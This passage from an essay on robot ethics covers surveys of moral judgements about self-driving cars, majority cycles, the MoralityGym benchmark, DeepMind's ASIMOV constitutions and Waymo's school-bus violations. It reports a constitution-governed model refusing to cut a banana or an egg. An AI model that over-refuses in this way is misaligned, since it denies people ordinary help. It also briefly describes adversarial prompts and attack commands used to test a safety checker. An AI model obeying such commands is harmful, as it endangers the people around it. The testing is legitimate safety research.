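More lifelike experiments address only some of these problems. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put people in a virtual car and had them choose whom to hit. The experiment also tested whether it mattered that potential victims were on a pavement, and included a condition that called for self-sacrifice. Participants generally spared as many people as possible, and other factors had limited influence. The result supports the Moral Machine's finding about numbers in a more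 realistic setting, but participants were still choosing between deaths. In 2023, Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević argued for using virtual reality to study ordinary, low-stakes traffic situations too, which are closer to what a delivery robot meets every day. They also argued for varying the driver's character as well as the outcome.

### Approving of one car and buying another

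People can also give different answers to different questions about the same car. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of people in the United States. In a survey of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but in another survey only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

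People approved of cars that minimise deaths but were less willing to buy one. In a survey of 259 people, participants imagined riding with a family member or another companion and rated how likely they were to buy each type of car. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs, and 19 for a car that minimised deaths when participants imagined that they and a family member would be sacrificed. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for other people to have, and 33 as a car to buy.

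Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else to have cars that minimise deaths but want their own cars to protect them. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule, as when schools require vaccinations. But participants mostly opposed a law of this kind. When 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a car, the median rating was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

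The law could therefore increase road deaths. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars halve the deaths among people who switch to them. If 40 per cent switch without the law and 20 per cent with it, the cars prevent 200 deaths without the law and 100 with it. The law would have to save more than 100 lives a year in unavoidable crashes to reduce deaths overall, which seems unlikely when such crashes are rare.

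These participants may have been consistent, since someone can sincerely think a sacrifice would be right and still not want to make it. But a designer has to choose which of their answers to use, because an objective learned from moral judgements would minimise deaths, while one learned from purchases would protect the passengers.

The figures come from people who were paid 25 cents per survey and asked to imagine a product they could not yet buy. Bonnefon and colleagues say that attitudes may change, and *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. But the gap between approving of the product and being willing to buy it appeared repeatedly, so reporting only the approval would give an unreliable summary of public opinion.

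### Whether people hold robots to different norms

A robot that learns from human conduct will learn norms for humans. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues tested whether people apply the same norms to robots in two online experiments with 316 participants, published in 2015. In their story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall, killing them all. Some participants read that a repairman could switch the train onto a side rail, where it would kill one miner. Others read the same story with an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in place of the repairman.

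*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that participants found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the repairman, and that far fewer thought the robot was wrong to make it. They blamed the repairman considerably more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for diverting it.

Later studies have not consistently found that people hold robots to different norms. According to *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026), thirteen studies that Malle's team published in 2025 found similar norms for humans and robots in dilemmas of this type. The main difference was that people blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) found parallel patterns of blame for robots in Japan and the United States. But *Who's to Blame?*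 (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine.

People do not always want robots to save the greater number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes rescue dilemmas in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing the two people who had caused it. An objective that only counted survivors would choose the rescue that participants judged less favourably.

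In one of the most recent tests, Chen and Xie gave the mine-train story to 1,002 adults in the United States in August 2025. They preregistered the experiment, meaning that they published their planned analysis before collecting data. Besides the repairman and the robot, they included a robot described as programmed by the company's engineers, and a version in which participants judged the engineers for programming it. The table shows the percentage who approved of diverting the train, or of programming the robot to do so.

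| Who participants judged | It is permissible | It should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| Robot | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Robot described as programmed by engineers | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9 | 65.3 |

The repairman and the robot did not differ reliably on either question. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval by 8 to 13 percentage points compared with the robot alone. The evidence for a difference from the repairman is weaker, because neither version with engineers differed from him by a statistically significant amount on whether the train should be diverted. Still, every real robot has designers, so the lower two rows describe real robots more accurately than the row for the robot alone.

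Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or to giving a machine such a decision at all. A different programme might satisfy people with the first objection but not those with the second.

A robot that removes impermissible actions and then picks the best of the rest also cannot satisfy some participants. Eighty-nine said that the train should be diverted even though diverting it was impermissible. Chen and Xie propose that in a tragic case the duty to save lives may override the ban on killing without cancelling it.

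When a robot's objective is learned from people, the way a survey describes the robot can matter even if the majority's verdict stays the same. Suppose a designer fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the percentages of respondents who said that the train should be diverted. The learned reward for diverting it would exceed the reward for doing nothing by 1.00 if the survey described a repairman, 1.31 if it described a robot and 0.63 if it described engineers programming a robot. A robot with any of these objectives would divert this train. But the difference in reward is about twice as large for the robot description as for the engineers description, so the robots could behave differently once the designer added other rewards, such as a penalty for acting on uncertain information.

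Learning from demonstrations has a related problem. If people excuse a frightened repairman who freezes but blame a robot that does the same, a robot that copies repairmen will learn conduct that the public does not accept from it. In care, people may instead want a robot to intervene less than a human would. *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots* (Wasielewska, 2021) reviews research in which people found it less acceptable for a robot than for a human to remove someone's autonomy. A care robot that learned from nurses when to override a patient's refusal could therefore do so too often, even if it copied the nurses perfectly.

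In Wasielewska's own survey of 40 Polish students, such differences depended on the case. The students judged humans and robots in stories based on Asimov's laws and gave them nearly the same overall scores, 8.05 and 7.88 out of 15. But they were more willing to approve of a human soldier who abandoned a mission to protect himself than of a robot that did the same. This difference makes sense if people think a soldier's life matters in a way that a robot's survival does not. The sample is too small to rule out other differences.

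### Predicting what people will accept

People disagree about particular cases, but their average judgements may still follow a pattern. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tested this in a preregistered study of 589 people in the United States, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation. The researchers drew up 100 ways of using or treating AI, and each participant judged 12. For each one, participants ticked whether it was risky, created benefit for someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

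Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. A model based on the five qualities explained 91.4 per cent of the variance in these averages when it predicted each application's rating from the data on the other 99. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6 per cent. This is good evidence that an objective based only on expected harms and benefits would leave out much of what people care about.

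But predicting an average is much easier than predicting one person's rating. About 70 people rated each application, so averaging cancelled out many individual differences. Only 36.7 per cent of the variance in individual ratings came from differences between the applications. The rest came from differences between people and from other variation in their answers. The public's average opinion can therefore be predictable even when people disagree a good deal.

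The same participants both ticked the qualities and rated acceptability, so someone who disliked an application might have ticked "dishonest" to express that dislike. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the ticks of people who found an application acceptable with those of people who found it unacceptable, giving both groups equal weight. Under this demanding test, the five qualities still explained a substantial 46.6 per cent of the variance, but this was about half the headline figure.

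Turning the model directly into a reward function would also be a mistake. If 20 more people in every 100 called an organisation's use of AI unnatural, its predicted rating fell by about 0.52, compared with about 0.33 if 20 more called it risky. A robot rewarded for its predicted rating might therefore accept more risk to seem less unnatural, which could make it more popular but would be difficult to justify to anyone it injured.

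Public expectations may also change. People with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22), and people tended to find the applications they knew best the most acceptable. The study measured everything at one time, so it cannot show whether people accept what they use or use what they already accept. If familiarity produces acceptance, as Deliveroo's chief executive believes, a company could change the expectations its robots are supposed to meet by putting more robots on the street.

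### When majorities go in a circle

Even if everyone's expectations were clear and never changed, combining them might not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three people each rank the robot's options at the lift.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Wait | Ask about the hurry | Ask the person to leave |
| Ben | Ask about the hurry | Ask the person to leave | Wait |
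| Dev | Ask the person to leave | Wait | Ask about the hurry |

Suppose a delivery robot finds someone in the lift it needs. It can wait, ask whether the person is in a hurry, or ask the person to leave. Ana puts the person in the lift first, and Ben wants the parcel delivered, politely if possible. Dev thinks strangers' plans are none of a robot's business, so it should either ask the person to leave or keep quiet. Each view is reasonable, but whatever the robot does, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative. If it waits, Ben and Dev would rather it had asked the person to leave. If it asks the person to leave, Ana and Ben would rather it had asked about the hurry. If it asks about the hurry, Ana and Dev would rather it had waited.

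No reward function can reproduce these majorities, just as none can reproduce Martin Peterson's circular ranking of the options in a dilemma. The best fit of the Bradley–Terry formula to the three people's comparisons gives all three actions the same reward. The robot would be as willing to ask the person to leave as to ask about the hurry, although two of the three people think asking about the hurry is better.

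When voting takes place in rounds, the winner depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the order can decide whether the wheelchair user keeps the lift. If the first vote is between waiting and asking about the hurry, waiting wins but then loses to asking the person to leave. If the first vote is between asking about the hurry and asking the person to leave, asking about the hurry wins but then loses to waiting.

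In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty extends beyond majority voting. He considered methods that follow every unanimous preference, rank each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and do not let one person dictate the result. With three or more options, no such method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking.

Designers can avoid cycles by using more information than rankings. The voting-based system averages people's weights, and averages cannot form a cycle, but the designer then has to compare how strongly Ana and Dev feel. Cycles also cannot arise if the options fall along a single line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The lift options run from most to least considerate, and only Dev's ranking doesn't fit that order. If he preferred the question to waiting, the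 question would beat both alternatives. A stable majority is therefore likely on a simple matter such as how many minutes a robot should wait. Cycles are more likely when people care about several things at once, such as speed, courtesy and privacy.

### From approval to acceptability

Even if a survey avoided all these problems and found a large, stable majority in favour of some conduct, showing that the conduct was acceptable would still require a further argument, as in Mark Chaney's case.

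The size of the Moral Machine cannot show whether its visitors were right about age. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, proved that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if each person judges independently and is more likely than not to choose the right answer. With 1,001 people who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time, and with a million it is almost certain to be right. But if each person is right only 49 per cent of the time, the majority of a million people is almost certain to be wrong. A prejudice that many people share also breaks the assumption that they judge independently.

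Behnam Taebi, who distinguished acceptance from acceptability in the case of the uranium plant, and the philosopher Ibo van de Poel have tried to connect the two ideas without equating them. They draw on wide reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls that starts from people's judgements about particular cases, general moral principles, and background theories about matters such as fairness and how society works. Where these conflict, people revise whichever has the least support from the rest until everything fits together. Van de Poel calls his account coherentist because a judgement gains support from how well it fits with the others. On this view, public approval is evidence about what is acceptable, but principles can outweigh it, and firm public judgements can be a reason to revise a principle.

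The method treats two of the Moral Machine's results differently. Visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people. This preference should probably be discarded, because it is hard to justify with a defensible principle and conflicts with the widely held view that people's lives matter equally. The preference for sparing children has more support, since a child who dies loses more years of life. But it conflicts with the German rule against distinctions by age, and thoughtful people could resolve that conflict either way.

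Taebi applies the method to nuclear waste repositories that several countries would share. People living today might accept such a repository, but the risks would also fall on later generations, whom nobody can survey. A smaller version of this problem arises with robots when a survey leaves out people who depend on clear pavements but rarely answer surveys.

Reflective equilibrium explains well why public opinion matters but is not decisive. It is less useful to an engineer who needs a number, because different people can reach different stable conclusions and the method gives no way to choose between them. If ethicists do the reflecting alone, they may also discard judgements that the public would have defended.

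### The careful and competent driver

Law expresses public expectations in a more settled form than a survey does. Legislators have to debate a law, publish it and apply it to everyone, and they can change it openly. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set out safety principles for self-driving vehicles. These principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles.

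Holding self-driving cars to the standard of a careful driver is more demanding than holding them to that of the average driver. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths over a given distance, and would cause only 40 if all of them were careful and competent. Self-driving cars that caused 60 over the same distance would make the roads safer but would still fall short of the careful driver. A reward function that only required the cars to beat current death rates would not capture this difference.

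The standard also settles, for British roads, a choice that Chen and Xie leave open, by judging the vehicle against a human driver rather than against special norms for machines. This helps because courts and driving examiners have long experience of what careful driving involves. The standard also avoids much of the Moral Machine's subject, because a careful driver mostly stays out of dilemmas by slowing down early, and the standard does not specify whom such a driver would hit if a collision were unavoidable.

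A legal standard for driving is a way to judge conduct, and a car cannot maximise it as an objective. Engineers still have to decide how much the car should slow down beside a parked van when a child might step out, and two careful drivers might choose different speeds. Legislators can also be wrong, as they were when they passed laws excluding disabled people from public places. A vehicle that meets the legal standard has a stronger claim to public acceptance than one that only did well in a poll, but someone it injures can still reasonably ask whether the standard was good enough.

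## Whether robots follow the moral terms they are given

Even when a law settles what a robot should do, the robot may not do it, either because its objective misstates what is acceptable or because it fails to act as a sound objective requires. At the lift, the robot with a displacement penalty of 4 has the first problem. It follows its objective exactly when it asks the wheelchair user to leave once the wait is long enough. A robot with a penalty of 1,000 has a sound objective, but if its camera misidentifies the wheelchair as an empty trolley, it still clears the lift and scores −990.

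Scoring a robot's conduct on its own objective can show whether the fault lies in the objective or in how the robot pursued it. If nothing else the robot could have done would have scored higher, only a new objective will help. If the conduct scored badly, the engineers should look at the robot's cameras, training or motors. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial robot, because they don't know what it optimises, but researchers can do it in simulation.

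### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that are given their norms explicitly. It contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, made from 11 layouts with different numbers of people, animals and robots on the tracks. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal, loses 100 if a trolley hits it, and loses a little for each step. This task reward does not depend on what happens to anyone else. The agent can pull levers that divert trolleys or, in some layouts, push someone onto the track.

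A separate "morality chain" ranks the norms. For each norm, a function M gives a policy a mark between 0 and 1, and the overall score is a weighted average of the marks:

score = (w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher norm's weight is 100 times the total of 1 and all the weights below it, so two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and a third ranked above them would have a weight of 20,200. A gain of one percentage point on a higher norm therefore outweighs any possible loss on the norms below it.

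In one layout, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever diverts it towards three others, and pushing a bystander onto the track stops it but kills the bystander. The table applies the formula to two rankings of the same two norms.

| Action | Deaths | Score if "do no personal harm" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
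| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

These figures make the benchmark's results harder to interpret than they seem. Under the first ranking, an agent that lets two extra people die loses only 0.002 from its score. Under the second, the best available action scores 0.796, so an agent that did everything right can score well below 1.

Rosen and colleagues compared five agents. One acted at random. Another learned from the task reward alone, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A third, PPO Shaped, also used PPO but subtracted from its reward 50 times a moral cost calculated from the chain. The last two used methods for constrained MDPs, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), to maximise the task reward subject to a limit of 0 on the moral cost. The table shows averages of the scores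 the paper reports for 14 combinations of layout and chain.

| Agent | What it optimised | Average score | Combinations in which it beat random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO Shaped | Task reward minus moral cost | 0.91 | 14 of 14 |
| CPO | Task reward, with a limit on moral cost | 0.74 | 12 of 14 |
| Random | Nothing | 0.45 | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Task reward, with a limit on moral cost | 0.25 | 1 of 14 |
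| PPO | Task reward only | 0.23 | 2 of 14 |

Plain PPO did badly because it was rewarded only for reaching the goal and staying out of the way of trolleys, and that is what it learned to do. An agent that acts at random probably scored higher because it sometimes pulls a lever by accident, while PPO walked efficiently past the levers.

PPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, received the norms but mostly didn't follow them. In four of the 14 combinations its score is identical to plain PPO's, which suggests that the two learned the same conduct. CPO had the same reward, costs and limit, and did far better, so much of the difference must come from the learning algorithms. But the limit was a poor one, because somebody dies in the example above whatever the agent does, and no policy could bring the cost of deaths down to 0. The scores therefore partly measure how each algorithm behaves when it cannot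 comply, and are weaker evidence of whether it would keep to a limit that it could meet.

Rosen and colleagues begin by criticising methods that reduce morality to a single reward or a simple constraint, yet the agent with a single reward came first every time in the benchmark. This result supports using one reward function, but less than it seems to, because the moral cost in the agent's reward uses the same weights as the score that judges it. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can optimise a measure of morality that the researchers chose and gave to it.

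Even so, PPO Shaped's reward appears to misstate the chain. On the most natural reading of the appendix, the training software divides each penalty by the sum of the weights. Where avoiding personal harm ranks first, the penalty is then about 50 points for pushing the bystander and 0.1 for two extra deaths. According to the appendix, each time step also carries a penalty of 0.1, and delaying the goal by a step loses up to another point through discounting. An agent that maximised this reward perfectly would let two more people die to save a single step, and that choice would barely affect the score. Rosen and colleagues do report that PPO Shaped and CPO often satisfied the highest norms at the expense of lower ones.

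The agents also had an easier task than a real robot would. They received the exact position of every person and trolley, and did not have to work out from camera images whether an object was a wheelchair.

### Constitutions in plain language

When roboticists were asked in 2009 why nobody had built Asimov's laws into robots, they answered that the laws are in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind gave a model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language placed at the start of every prompt. The model then classifies a proposed instruction as violating the constitution or not. This classification replaces both the numerical penalty and the formal checks used for SLEEC rules.

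To test this, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark. They began with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator drew it in. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new picture, each with good and bad instructions. Context matters because cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but not for a butler. Other questions came from 338,265 injuries that American hospitals recorded in 2023, and from moral dilemmas, some based on science fiction.

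People voted on which instructions were undesirable. Their labels cover 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the evaluation set and none of the roughly 2.9 million model-generated questions outside it, so fairly little of the benchmark is based on human judgment.

Gemini also wrote a rule against each danger it had generated, for example "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Software assembled the rules into constitutions and dropped overlapping rules. To amend a rule, a model generated a situation in which following it would go wrong, wrote an exception, and repeated this until it found no more such situations. For instance, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

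The team tried 339 constitutions and measured how often the model's answers matched people's labels. They also tested an "adversary" mode, prompting the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement, normal mode (%) | Agreement, adversary mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
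| Asimov's three laws after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5 | 54.0 |
| What a "good person" would do, after one amendment | 929 | 88.8 | 61.3 |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 |

Sermanet and colleagues' best result, 84.3 per cent, is the average of the two figures in the last row. Under normal conditions, the constitution in that row raised agreement by only about 4 points. Some of the gain may come from the wording of the question, since the model without a constitution had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a rule. Some may also come from picking the best of 339 constitutions on the same questions that produced the scores.

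The improvement in adversary mode is much larger, but in that mode the model without a constitution was mostly following the prompt. The experiment is therefore better evidence that detailed rules protect a robot from tampering than that they improve its everyday judgement. But the best constitution is about as long as a short novel, which undermines the argument that people can read and correct it. Amending also made Asimov's laws worse on both measures.

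*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) reports higher figures for dilemmas drawn from science fiction. The model agreed with people 79.4 per cent of the time without a constitution and 95.8 per cent with one. But the evaluation set has only 264 labelled answers to 51 questions, and the researchers kept a label only when people reached a consensus. This excludes the cases on which people disagree, which surveys of public expectations show are often the ones where a designer most needs guidance.

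The percentage of cases in which the model agrees with people doesn't show why they disagree in the rest. The fault may lie in the rules or in how the model applies them. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because it treated the banana as a fragile item. The rule about protecting fragile things is sensible, but the model misapplied it. The model also objected to cutting an egg, because its constitution prohibits harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues hesitate to call this a mistake, since some people do object to using animals for food. Another generated rule prohibited robots from touching door handles without adult supervision. That would severely limit a delivery robot, though a care home might want it.

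### From judging to acting

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) explains that carrying out a reasonable instruction can lead to harm because of forces, geometry or the way the robot's body moves. For example, a model with a sound constitution might rightly approve of helping a patient out of a chair, but the robot might then grip the patient's arm too hard.

Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body, but they built only the part that judges commands. They tested it on seven kinds of attack against a self-driving system, such as commands to ignore a stop sign or hit a pedestrian. The checker caught all seven with some constitutions, and also with no constitution when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. Seven cases are too few to say which method is safer,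 but a second check seems worth having.

Later versions of the benchmark come closer to testing action. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos in which a danger develops and tests whether models respect a particular robot's limits, for instance by pointing only at objects its safety instructions allow. Models that the team trained on worked examples of such reasoning outperformed all the leading general models on these tests, which suggests that some of the failures come from a lack of training and can be fixed.

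According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, ASIMOV-2.0 revealed three weaknesses. Models understood danger better in text than in video or action, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body, and small models that run on the robot scored lower than large ones in a data centre. The last weakness is a problem for designers because a robot on a pavement often has no time to wait for a response from a data centre. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic. *ARC* considers this test necessary but insufficient, because passing a test of the model does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

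### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. Hardly anyone disputes this norm, but cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly failed to follow it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October 2025 after media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). In a letter to the company, NHTSA described a Waymo car that came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and drove around it. The school district in Austin, Texas, later counted 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars in that school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped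 school buses*.

Waymo gave its own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. Like the robot that blocked Mark Chaney, the cars misapplied a feature meant for giving way.

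Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this behaviour and said that no collisions had occurred. Between 5 and 17 November 2025 it updated every affected car, so that moving out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

By this account, a change in the cars' predictions set off the behaviour, and the company's repair changed a priority. The two are consistent, because a car that puts staying put first will still wait even if it wrongly concludes that it is blocking the bus. But the recall report doesn't mention a reward function or any other objective, so it would be a guess to say either that the cars were maximising the wrong quantity or that their objective was sound and only the predictions failed.

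An incident after the update had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that came upon a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

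The car stopped as the law required and moved only after a person gave it false information. This is a problem for proposals to make robots acceptable by referring hard cases to a human, at least when that human is far away and has only a moment to look. The person's error doesn't absolve the car's designers, who decided how much weight the car would give the person's answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

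In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the update had worked and what had caused the later incidents, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

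Neither statement shows whether the cars now follow the rule. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and the query came nearly a year after that. If there had been 10 incidents in the first period and 12 in the second, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen by about 80 per cent. Citations are also an incomplete measure, since the first incident Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to one. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot work out the rate.
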